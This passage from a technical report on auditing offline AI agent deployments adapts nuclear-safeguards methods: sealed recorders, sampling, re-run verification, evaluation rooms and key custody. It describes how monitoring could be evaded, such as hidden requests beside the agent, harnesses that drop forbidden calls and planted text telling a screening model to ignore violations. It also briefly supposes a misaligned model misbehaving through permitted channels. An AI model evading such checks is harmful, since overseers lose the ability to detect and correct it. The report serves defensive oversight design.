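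The 90-day totals assume that the error is the same every day. If a 1% error varied at random, the daily errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 4,700 seconds, enough for 1,900 hidden actions. Constant errors are more dangerous because an operator can create them. The operator could slow the server by 5% during the auditor's first speed test and later use the difference for hidden work. The auditor should therefore compare the result with the speed of an identical server elsewhere.

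Measuring busy time can also miss work that runs alongside the agent's. When a processor writes text for one request, it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for a second request in little extra time. If a short hidden request slows the agent's writing by 2%, it adds 0.04 seconds per action, or 800 seconds a day, which is only 1.6% of the explained time. The operator gets as much hidden text as the agent writes, about 4 million tokens a day. A balance with a 5% error would probably miss this.

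One possible remedy is to fill the server's spare capacity with calculations that the auditor can check, so that hidden work would delay or displace some of them. The calculations would have to occupy both the processors' arithmetic units and their memory, or the operator could still use whichever was free. Under these assumptions, filling the idle hours would take at least 40 kWh of extra electricity a day, which is feasible for a server on mains power but not for a battery-powered field device.

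## Checking the records: sampling, re-running and confidentiality

The auditor who arrives at the isolated server on day 90 has to check what the recorders captured, whatever the operator may have hidden elsewhere. The records contain 1.8 million actions in about 73 GB of files, far more than anyone can read, and may include text that the auditor isn't allowed to see.

### The order of a visit

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on those before it. A valid signature means little if someone has opened the recorder, and nobody should spend days reading a log that fails its signature check. A sensible sequence is:

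1. Inspect the seals, enclosures and cables, and compare every opening with the repair log.
2. Read the recorders' health logs for gaps, clock errors and full disks.
3. Verify the signatures, and check that the record extends the checkpoint from the last visit.
4. Match the operator's own log against the recorders' files.
5. Select records at random.
6. Examine their content, and re-run some of the model's work.
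7. Investigate anything that doesn't fit.
8. Report the result.

The first four steps should take a day or two. Hashing 73 GB at 500 MB per second takes about two and a half minutes, so most of that time goes to inspecting hardware. Standard safeguards agreements also let inspectors check that instruments work and are correctly calibrated. The auditor can test each recorder in the same way, by sending a known message through it and confirming that the message appears in the file.

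For step 4, the operator should hand over its own log before it learns what the recorders contain. Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, expects nuclear inspectors to insist on this order, because an operator that saw their measurements first could base its declaration on them. The rule is harder to apply to the isolated server, whose operator can watch the same cables as the recorders. The IAEA's "mailbox" system suggests a remedy. Some plants send operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors who arrive at short notice compare it with what they find. Similarly, the offline harness could send the gateway a hash of its log every night for the gateway to sign. A dishonest operator would then have to falsify each day's log that same day, without knowing which records the auditor would later check.

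To check nuclear material, the IAEA counts items to find missing ones, weighs or scans them to find any with a fraction removed, and needs laboratory analysis to detect small amounts taken over a long time. The auditor can detect missing log entries, and both large and small changes to entries, with a single check that compares the hashes in the two logs.

### How many records to check

The IAEA estimates how many items to check with this formula:

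$$n \approx N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of items, $d$ is the number of false ones, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing them all. For nuclear material, inspectors calculate $d$ from the amount a state would need to steal. If a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a state must empty at least four to get 8 kg. To keep the chance of missing all four at 10%, inspectors need to check 88 containers.

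For the isolated server, $N$ is 1.8 million. The table's figures are based on a 5% chance of missing every violation and on a person checking one record a minute, eight hours a day.

| Violations in the record | Records to check | Working days for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | about 3,000 | 6 |
| 100 | about 53,000 | 111 |
| 10 | about 466,000 | 971 |
| 1 | 1.71 million | 3,563 |

Sampling is therefore good at catching frequent violations but will probably miss a single one. If an agent breaks a rule once in every thousand actions, a sample of 3,000 actions will almost certainly include a violation, even if the log were a thousand times longer. If the agent broke the rule only once in 90 days, the sample has a 1 in 600 chance of including that violation.

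The number of violations depends on how the operator cheats. Leaking 1 GB of documents as ordinary text takes 50,000 actions at 20 kB each, and a random sample of about 110 actions would probably include at least one of them. Copying the same documents to a USB drive takes one command, which a sample of that size would probably miss.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. The IAEA treats the chance of selecting a false item separately from the chance of identifying it. If the auditor recognises only half of the violations, the sample needed for the first row doubles to about 6,000. If there is only one violation, an auditor who reads all 1.8 million records has a 50% chance of finding it.

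The auditor should draw the sample only after step 3 has fixed the record, using random numbers that the operator can't predict. Some periods merit heavier sampling, such as the hours around a cabinet opening. If the sample contains a violation, the auditor can draw another to find out how common the problem is, as nuclear inspectors do when they find a false item.

### Screening every record

Many rules can be checked without sampling because a program can check every record. In the folder example, the transfer log lists 40,000 transfers, and a short script can compare every destination with the permitted folder in seconds. This check would find even a single forbidden copy, if the gateway recorded it.

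Rules that require judgment are harder to check. A language model could screen all the text, about 9 billion tokens at 5,000 per action, in about 11 days on a server that reads 9,600 tokens per second. That is manageable, but the screener may make too many errors. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the auditor gets 18,000 false alarms, which would take more than seven weeks to read. The IAEA also typically accepts a false-alarm probability of about 1% when it tests material accounts, but those tests are far fewer than an agent's actions.

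Suppose the record contains ten real violations and the screener catches nine. A second model then reviews the flags, keeping 90% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms. A person would have about 900 flags to read, which takes two days, and would see eight of the ten violations. A random sample of 3,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including even one violation. These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if their developers trained them on similar text.

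Measured error rates for this task are hard to find. Cankaya's draft lists several early systems, including an inspector built on Anthropic's Claude that distinguishes training from ordinary use by power and temperature readings. Another, Agentic Witnessing, has a model read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The draft gives no error rates for either. In the *Hearsay* tests, where AI models looked for altered records, the best model wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. That task was different and probably harder, but the same rate here would produce 90,000 false alarms.

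The auditor can measure the screening model's error rates at each visit by mixing known violations and known harmless actions into the batch. Some of the planted violations should contain text that tells the model to ignore them, because a real agent's record may contain such instructions too. The auditor should also keep old records available so that newer software can check them. Cankaya points out that a cheat would then have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

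### Why a re-run may not match

A recorder on the cable captures the text that leaves the model's machine, but not what produced it. The operator could have loaded a different model, or a person could have typed the reply. Re-execution checks for this by running the approved model on the recorded input and comparing its output with the recorded text. This is necessary to verify a claim that only the approved model ran, but not to verify compliance with the folder rule, because a forbidden transfer breaks that rule no matter who ordered it.

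Two runs can differ even when nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A processor running a language model adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it handles together.

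The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in an offline system that turns documents into lists of numbers for searching. Changing the number of inputs processed together shifted the values by about one ten-millionth at 32-bit precision and one ten-thousandth at 16-bit. One 8-bit format shifted them by up to 0.03. But in a model that generates text, even a tiny shift can change the next word when two words are almost equally likely, and everything after that word may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs.

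### Re-runs that tolerate small differences

One answer is to always do the additions in the same order. *Verde* (2025) does this with a software library called RepOps, so that different processors give identical results. Several parties run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. At least one party must be honest, and that could be the auditor, using its own machine. But the operator would have to run the agent on this software from the start.

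*TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) without changing the order of calculations. The auditor feeds the text back through the model and checks that the new activations match the fingerprint closely enough. The fingerprints take up less than a thousandth of the space of the full activations. In the paper's own tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

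*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers, at up to 100 times the speed of the original generation. Checking is faster because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to generate them one at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that TOPLOC, with its single threshold for all models, fails to detect minor changes such as quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits). The threshold seems to be the main problem, since the team could detect 4-bit quantization from TOPLOC's fingerprints within a few tokens after calibrating the test to each model.

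Their other objection, which matters more for a behavioral record, is that a fingerprint doesn't prove the model wrote the text, only that the model could process it. An operator could type a reply by hand, run it through the approved model and store a perfect fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, closes most of this gap by also checking how the model chose its words. A model gives each possible token a score $\ell$. The software adds random noise $g$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed that generated the noise, the re-run should pick the same token almost every time. The auditor scores any difference as:

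$$\delta = (\ell_a + T g_a) - (\ell_r + T g_r)$$

Here $a$ is the token that the auditor's re-run picks and $r$ is the recorded one. The score is zero if they match, small if rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and large if the model would not have chosen the recorded token.

In tests on three models, with about a million tokens for each setup, more than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. With false alarms held to 1%, the method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The agent on the isolated server writes about 200 tokens per action, so the auditor would need two to 25 actions to detect these changes. A sample of 3,000 actions makes 120 batches of 25, about one of which would raise a false alarm at the 1% rate.

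Results were weaker when the auditor's hardware differed from the operator's. For one of the three models, the basic score then couldn't reliably detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. The parties should also agree in advance on a rule for setting the seed, such as deriving it from the entry's number. An operator that could choose the seed freely might try thousands until one produced the reply it wanted.

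### Exact re-runs

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors don't need to tolerate any difference. In his tests with standard software on Nvidia processors, repeated runs matched bit for bit when conditions were the same, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software let parallel calculations add to a total in whatever order they finished. To repeat a run exactly, the auditor needs to know:

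- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in the format that the server used
- how the server divided the work between processors
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the server processed together at each step

The auditor also needs the temperature and the seed. Normally only the batch size changes while a model is running, and it should always be one on a server with one agent.

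Re-running a model doesn't require the original processors. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates the processors' rounding. It exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values in the most complicated part of a small model. So far it covers only Nvidia hardware and models of a simpler design than most of the largest ones, and it doesn't cover training. An agency that retrains its model every week could therefore prove which version answered a prompt, but not how it made that version.

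A critic of Cankaya's overall design objected that exact re-runs require every piece of software to behave identically, and that any update could break this. After Cankaya replied that most current software already meets the condition, the critic conceded the point for running models but not for training them. The isolated server is an easier case than a large data centre, because its software shouldn't change between visits without a record.

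Exact re-runs may also expose a hidden request that runs alongside the agent's and that a balance of processor time could miss. The second request raises the batch size from one to two, which usually changes the rounding. This may not change the recorded words, so the server would also have to send the recorder a hash of some internal values with each reply. The hashes would total about 58 MB over 90 days. The test could still miss the request, because some batch sizes give identical results. An operator could also use software that gives the same results at every batch size, unless the agreement forbids it.

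### What re-running costs

Each request to the agent's model contains about 105,000 tokens, because the harness resends the earlier messages. At 9,600 tokens per second, an identical server could check 3,000 requests with a tolerant method in about nine hours. An exact re-run would take about 44 hours at 2.5 seconds per action, because the auditor has to repeat the 20 earlier actions the same way the server first ran them.

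Imitating the operator's processors on CPUs is much slower than using the same type of processor. By Cankaya's figures, one CPU would need at least 300 days to check 3,000 requests to a model with 70 billion parameters. Checking 100 requests would take around ten days, or one day on ten CPUs. The auditor could therefore check most of the sample on the operator's type of processor and a few requests by imitating it on CPUs, in case the processors themselves have been rigged.

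A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the re-run. It shows cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data that went into it. Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya uses the same measurement, 803 seconds per proof, but is more hopeful because he would prove one pass over the finished text instead of a separate pass for each token. At that speed, one processor could prove 3,000 requests in 28 days. However, the measurement was for only 2,048 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of the agent's requests.

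### Examining secrets without taking them away

An operator with classified prompts won't let an auditor leave with 3,000 of them. The IAEA has a similar problem with industrial and military secrets, and the Additional Protocol allows "managed access", in which a state can shield sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Cankaya's design does this with an evaluation room inside the operator's building. The auditor already holds the hashes, which commit the operator to the text without revealing it. A check then works like this:

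1. The auditor sends in the hashes that it has picked, over a link that carries data one way.
2. The operator supplies the matching text and the settings needed for a re-run.
3. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, check the text against the hashes.
4. Each computer has the model's work re-run and screens the text for violations.
5. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree.

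Cankaya recommends at least three such computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Like the duplicate recorders, they should share as few components as possible. Both sides see all of the computers' output.

The re-run needs powerful processors that nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes keeping the claimed answer from them. A small trusted device sends the inputs to the processor, waits for its result, and compares that result with the claimed answer. A rigged processor can't simply copy the claimed answer because it never receives it. The auditor of the isolated server could therefore even borrow the operator's spare hardware.

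The AI evaluation room is a larger version of an information barrier, the pass-or-fail machine used in warhead inspection. Cankaya cites two examples: CIVET, which runs jointly written software on simple, inspectable hardware, and TRIS, which uses custom electronics for a single test of a radiation spectrum. Both check a narrow property of a physical object. An AI evaluation room has to run large models and new screening software, so it can't be nearly as simple. The duplicate machines have to make up for that added complexity, and nobody has yet built the whole system and tested it against attacks.

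Even a "pass" or "fail" can leak secrets if the auditor writes the screening software. A dishonest auditor could make it report "fail" whenever a certain bit of a secret is 1. With a separate verdict for each of 3,000 records, the auditor could extract 3,000 bits, enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. Both sides should therefore approve and sign the software first, and the room should release one combined verdict unless a record fails, in which case it can limit the result to the hashes of the suspicious records.

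Deliberate faults also leak information, because each failure to agree sends one bit. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a limit for faults and investigate if the faults exceed it.

### Fault or fraud

Cankaya separates three kinds of failure. If the operator can't supply text that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If a re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have declared false settings or run something else, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the evaluation computers disagree, any of the parties may be at fault. He leaves open what an investigation should involve, and this is probably the least developed part of his design.

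The IAEA's procedure is a starting point. Inspectors call an inconsistency in the records a discrepancy and look for an innocent explanation. If they can't find one, material may be missing. They treat large differences in the material balance as possible anomalies from the start.

In the isolated server example, suppose that an exact re-run of one action from day 57 gives the wrong internal values. The auditor should first repeat it on another machine. If the mismatch remains, the auditor can try other settings, since the pattern of rounding helps to identify what really ran. If the previous software version gives a match, that would suggest somebody forgot to report an update. If a batch size of two gives a match, the model was handling another request at the same moment, and the operator should produce that request. If it isn't in the recorder's file either, it bypassed the recorder, and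 a clerical error is no longer a good explanation.

The parties should agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that sets a deadline for each of these steps and lists the extra data the operator must release. The procedure should also state how often equipment fails when no one is cheating. If tests show one unexplained mismatch in 10,000 re-runs, a sample of 3,000 will usually contain none. Three or more would occur by chance in only about one visit in 280, so three would be a sensible threshold for replacing hardware and widening the sample.

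Readers of Cankaya's draft raised a serious objection to relying on AI screeners here. If screeners often raise false alarms, a cheat can succeed without evading them, by keeping its violations rare enough to look like ordinary errors and waiting for the auditor to get used to dismissing flags. More procedure won't fix this, because the number of false alarms depends on the screener. Auditors should therefore base accusations on mechanical checks where they can, and treat a screener's flag only as a reason for a person to look.

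### Deterring an operator that wants to stay hidden

An auditor doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from cryptography, meaning one that cheats only if it expects to escape notice. Cheating doesn't pay when:

$$p \times C > G$$

Here $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is the loss from being caught, and $G$ is the expected gain. INTELLECT-2 relied on similar incentives. Contributors were rewarded for valid work, penalised for invalid work, and not told which results would be checked.

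The condition is easy to meet when violations are frequent. If the agent commits 1,800 violations, a sample of 3,000 detects at least one with 95% probability, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. For ten violations the penalty must be about 60 times the gain, and for a single violation 600 times. Repeated visits help a little, but an operator that commits ten violations in every interval between visits has only about a 23% chance of being caught by sampling within four years. Rare but valuable violations therefore require a mechanical check of every record or a gateway that blocks the violations.

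Deterrence also assumes that the cheat cares about what happens afterwards. A government about to leave an agreement may not, as North Korea showed. Another reader of the draft pointed out that a misaligned model might not either, and that it could misbehave through permitted channels while every hash and re-run matched. An exact re-run would show that the approved model produced the harmful action, which is useful to know, but it would not have deterred the model.

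### Reporting the result

The IAEA usually sends a state its inspection results within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. It treats these results as preliminary because some analysis may still be under way. An AI auditor could use the same deadline, though it should report a proven violation sooner if the harm is continuing.

An auditor should claim only what the checks support. If 3,000 random records from the isolated server contain no violation, and the auditor would have recognised one, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a thousand broke the rule. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent never broke it unless a reliable check covered every action. The audit report should therefore give the sample size and the measured error rates of any screening software, and list the records that the operator withheld.

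## Who installs the recorder, holds the keys and inspects

Before day 1, somebody had to install the two recorders in the operator's building, certify their keys and secure the right to return for the checks on day 90. Nuclear operators and inspectors have negotiated such arrangements for decades, most directly where both sides use the same instrument.

### Joint-use equipment

Joint-use equipment supplies data to both the plant operator and the inspectors, which can save both sides money. The operator may own the equipment, as with the 142 neutron detectors that track plutonium powder. A formal arrangement sets out how the two sides share the equipment and its data.

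An operator that owns the equipment still has limited control over it. Tolk and colleagues explain that the IAEA authenticates the equipment, then puts it under its own seal. After that, the operator's staff can access it only with an inspector present, and only IAEA personnel may maintain the security-critical parts. The operator doesn't pay for that maintenance, but a repair may have to wait for a technician to travel to the site. The IAEA must approve any upgrade in advance, and a large one may need a new vulnerability review.

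The operator may also have to wait for the data, because the IAEA can withhold at least some of it until the operator has submitted its declaration. This keeps the declaration independent of the data. If the delay would cause the operator serious problems, joint use may be unsuitable.

This is a good reason to let the operator of the isolated server keep the harness's log and to give the auditor separate recorders. The operator needs the log every day to fix faults and may want to change the harness every week. If one joint-use program served as both harness and recorder, the auditor would have to approve each change.

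The nightly hash proposed for the auditor's visit would also shorten the operator's wait for recorder data from as much as 90 days to one. Once the gateway has signed the hash of a day's log, the operator can safely see what the recorders captured that day, because it can no longer adjust its own account to match.

### What authentication costs the operator

Workers at the plant that had left its sensor cables exposed had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit into a finished building, which cost far more than it would have during construction. They needed the junction boxes because a cable can be pulled through only a limited length of conduit.

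The later inspections add to the expense. Tolk and colleagues note that tamper-indicating surfaces are often hard to reach, so inspectors may need scaffolding, and that the operator has to take staff off other work to escort them.

The operator of the isolated server could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale by putting the harness computer and the model in different rooms. If both sit in one cabinet with the recorders beside them, only a metre or two of cable needs protection.

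Escorts would probably cost more than hardware. On each visit, the auditor needs up to two days for the first checks and about six more to read 3,000 records. With four visits a year, one escort would spend around 32 working days with the auditor. A disconnected deployment can't use remote maintenance over an encrypted link, which Tolk and colleagues suggest could replace some visits. It could still use their other suggestion, active tamper sensors that make routine inspection of every surface unnecessary.

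Authentication benefits honest operators too. If nobody can authenticate the data, an error or interference by a third party may put a lawful plant under suspicion.

### Testing a system that the operator built

Sometimes the operator's own system is the only practical source of data. *Authentication of an Operator-provided Containment and Surveillance (C&S) System* (Rundquist and Watkins, 1987) describes a computer-controlled portal monitor at the Fast Critical Assembly, a Japanese research facility. Protecting and checking every component separately would have been too expensive, so the IAEA studied other methods. These included recording the sensors' signals on its own equipment and triggering the operator's sensors at random to test whether the whole chain from sensor to record worked correctly.

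An auditor could test an AI operator's log in a similar way, with a sealed device that sends harmless tool calls at random times. If the log drops a share $q$ of all calls, the chance that $n$ tests reveal it is:

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a log drops 1% of calls, 300 tests would give a 95% chance of detecting the problem. That is only three or four tests a day over 90 days. But the formula assumes that the log drops calls at random. A harness rigged to hide violations would drop only the forbidden calls, so some tests have to imitate violations, such as by copying a decoy file to a location outside the assigned folder. The tests also have to look like the agent's real calls, or the harness will record only the tests.

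In *Authentication of operator-designed monitoring systems*, Mangan, Sonnier and Drayer suggest features that operators can build in from the start to make this kind of testing easier.

### Who could hold the recorder and its keys

The recorder's private signing key stays inside its sealed core, but someone must hold two other keys. One certifies new recorders, and its holder could approve a fake one. The other decrypts the outside copy of the record, and its holder decides whether anyone else can read it.

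| Custodian | Incentive problem | Secrecy problem | Who could block an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | It would be checking itself | Smallest, since nothing has to leave the site | The operator |
| Developer | It may prefer to blame the operator, or to hide the model's faults | It could read its customer's prompts | The developer, or the operator by refusing entry |
| Government inspectorate | It may go easy on its own government's agencies | It could pass on commercial or foreign secrets | The government, or the operator by refusing entry |
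| Several parties together | Some of them may collude | Each additional party could leak | Depends on how they divide the keys |

Operator custody is cheap and fits the rules of a classified site. It may be good enough for an agency that wants to supervise its own staff. But an outsider would have to rely on an operator that can falsify the record or withhold it, as Iran withheld the IAEA's recordings.

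The developer understands its own system well, and it has more leverage than most outsiders because it can refuse to supply the next model. But it has a commercial stake in what an inspection finds, and an agency that has retrained the model on secret data will not want the developer to read the results. If the agency downloaded an open model, there may be no developer willing to do the job.

A government inspectorate could have legal powers that a company lacks, but it is a poor judge of its own government's secret projects unless it answers to another body, such as a parliament or a court. Inspections abroad raise the risk of spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the inspected party should be able to verify what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed, because an inspector's promise to ignore secrets isn't enough. It adds that states must consider what future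 AI could infer from data that an inspectorate stores today.

Proposals for rival governments therefore tend to involve shared custody. Daley imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat for an agreement between the United States and China. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where agreed software checks private data and reveals only the result. Harack thinks existing protected processors are probably adequate for commercial models, but warns against relying on them to keep state secrets from a great power.

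The parties can also divide the decryption key mathematically into $n$ shares, one for each party, so that any $k$ parties can open the record together and any $n-k+1$ can block access by refusing. With $n=3$ and $k=2$, no single party can read the record or block access to it, but with $k=3$, any one party can block access.

No choice of $k$ settles the dispute, because either the operator has a veto over opening the record or the others can open it without the operator's consent, which the operator will resist. A reasonable compromise for the isolated server is to give one share each to the operator, the auditor and an arbitrator whom both accept, with a threshold of two. The operator and auditor would open the record together on ordinary visits. If the operator refused, the auditor would have to persuade the arbitrator. The operator could accept this more easily if the record were opened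 only inside an evaluation room that limits what information can leave.

### What European law requires

The AI Act's logging rule covers a high-risk system's whole lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs should help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain at minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that matched and the people who verified the results.

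The duty to keep logs is also limited. Article 19, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An offline system's log normally isn't under the developer's control. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation that uses the system, so the operator would be keeping the log of its own conduct. Six months covers two visits at 90-day intervals, which leaves little time for a long dispute.

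None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include policing and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation lists delays in technical standards as one reason. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether weekly retraining would count as a significant change.

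Many disconnected deployments will fall outside the act. The European Commission confirms that AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, whoever runs them. Recital 24 of the act justifies this by the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. Some cases will be hard to classify because, as a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog points out, national security is difficult to separate from public security. A police force and an intelligence service could run the same agent on identical servers, with only the police force required to have a log.

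The AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The amended act gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can inspect premises, with police help if necessary, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to retain data. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers should make an audit much harder to block, but an order to retain data can preserve only data that someone has recorded.

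### What the draft standards say about the writer

Standards could fill this gap by requiring a record from someone other than the audited party. The drafts current in September 2026 do not require one.

| Document | Stage | Independent writer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, on AI logging | Final draft | Allowed, not required |
| prEN 18229-1, its European counterpart | Draft under approval | Not mentioned in its published scope |
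| IETF draft on identity management for AI agents | Working-group draft | A separate server issues permissions, but the draft doesn't require a second record of actions |
| NIST AI 300-1, on documenting models and datasets | First public draft | None |
| NIST AI 200-2, on evaluating AI systems | First public draft | None |

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a version of the international standard, allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system and accepts entries from external observers. Under it, organisations choose which events to log according to risk and justify their criteria. An operator could therefore follow the standard's design rules with a log that only the operator writes. A separate clause on third-party access concerns only who can read a log.

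Smith (2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. This matters because companies that follow a standard officially cited by the EU are presumed to comply with the law. If the finished standards resemble the drafts, a self-written log may well satisfy a regulator even though it can't settle whether an auditor's claim is true.

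The draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is stricter about integrity and requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao and colleagues found that the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that the agent on the isolated server copied a file without showing where the file went, which is the one fact needed to check the folder rule. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future guidance call for each deployment to have a named second writer for every class of consequential action, and for routine comparison of the two records. This short addition would probably be the most useful one the standards bodies could make.

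### Which inspectors rely on instruments

Arms control treaties offer some evidence on who should inspect. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and inspectors came from an institution in 5%. In treaties among many states, inspectors came from an institution in 47% of cases.

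Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other. For example, under the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The IAEA, an institutional inspector, uses cameras and seals for much of that kind of work.

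This pattern doesn't prove that institutions cause states to accept instruments, since the institutions in the sample may simply have had more sites to watch, or technologies that suit cameras. The analysis also came from a two-day research event, and it counts what treaties provide for, not how well the monitoring worked. Still, the pattern has a plausible economic explanation. An inspectorate with hundreds of servers can spread the cost of a well-tested recorder across all of them, which an auditor with one client can't do.

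### Which IAEA tools might transfer

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) identifies 24 verification tools used by the IAEA and looks for an AI counterpart to each. She rates the tools on how technically complex they are, whether they need international cooperation, who would want them, and how soon they could be ready.

| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
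|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and audits | Medium |
| Itemized list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The database scores highest because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version gathers new items twice a day, and software tags and ranks them before analysts confirm or discard each one. Voluntary reporting depends on developers' goodwill, although Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could encourage them to report. The hardware list scores low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

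These ratings are one researcher's judgment of how easy each tool would be to introduce, and they are a poor guide to how well it would detect cheating. A public database might reveal that an agency had bought an offline system, but not what the agent did on day 57. The hardware list would be more useful to the auditor of the isolated server. Its low rating is too pessimistic in that case, because an operator could agree to supply the list in an ordinary contract.

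Krawec's broader lesson is that the IAEA compares information from states, its own inspections and outside sources. The auditor could do the same on a small scale by checking the operator's purchase records against the machines in the room.

### The argument over an IAEA for AI

Politicians and company leaders have often suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, but critics reply that the technology is too different. The same processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continuous revision. Recruitment would also be difficult. They estimate that inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading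 AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Enforcement is another weakness. The IAEA could report what North Korea and Iran had done but couldn't make either country readmit inspectors. States also hesitate to demand a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. They oppose giving the work to the IAEA and favour a new organisation modelled partly on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

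Military secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle. In Daley's account, a state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance and leads to demands for more access. Better analysis software can make this worse because it finds more secrets, as well as more violations, in the same data. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which needed inspections most. More recent precedents are also discouraging. Help Net Security notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has lacked a working verification system for decades, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

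These objections are strong against a global agency, but most of them don't apply to the verification techniques. Krawec takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA, and argues that critics have mostly judged the analogy by looking at the organisation as a whole. A fibre-optic seal, a signed record or a random sample works the same way whether a treaty or a software licence requires it. A developer could require two sealed recorders and four visits a year as a condition of supplying a model for offline use, and withhold future versions if the operator refused. An insurer or a large customer could ask for the same.

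A contract can't do everything an institution does, though. It doesn't give the auditor the right to search a building the operator never mentioned, or a second government's records to compare. It also works only if the operator needs something from the other party, as a company does when it wants next year's model. An army that already has the weights on its own disks may need nothing, in which case the requirement would have to come from its own government or from a treaty that government had signed.
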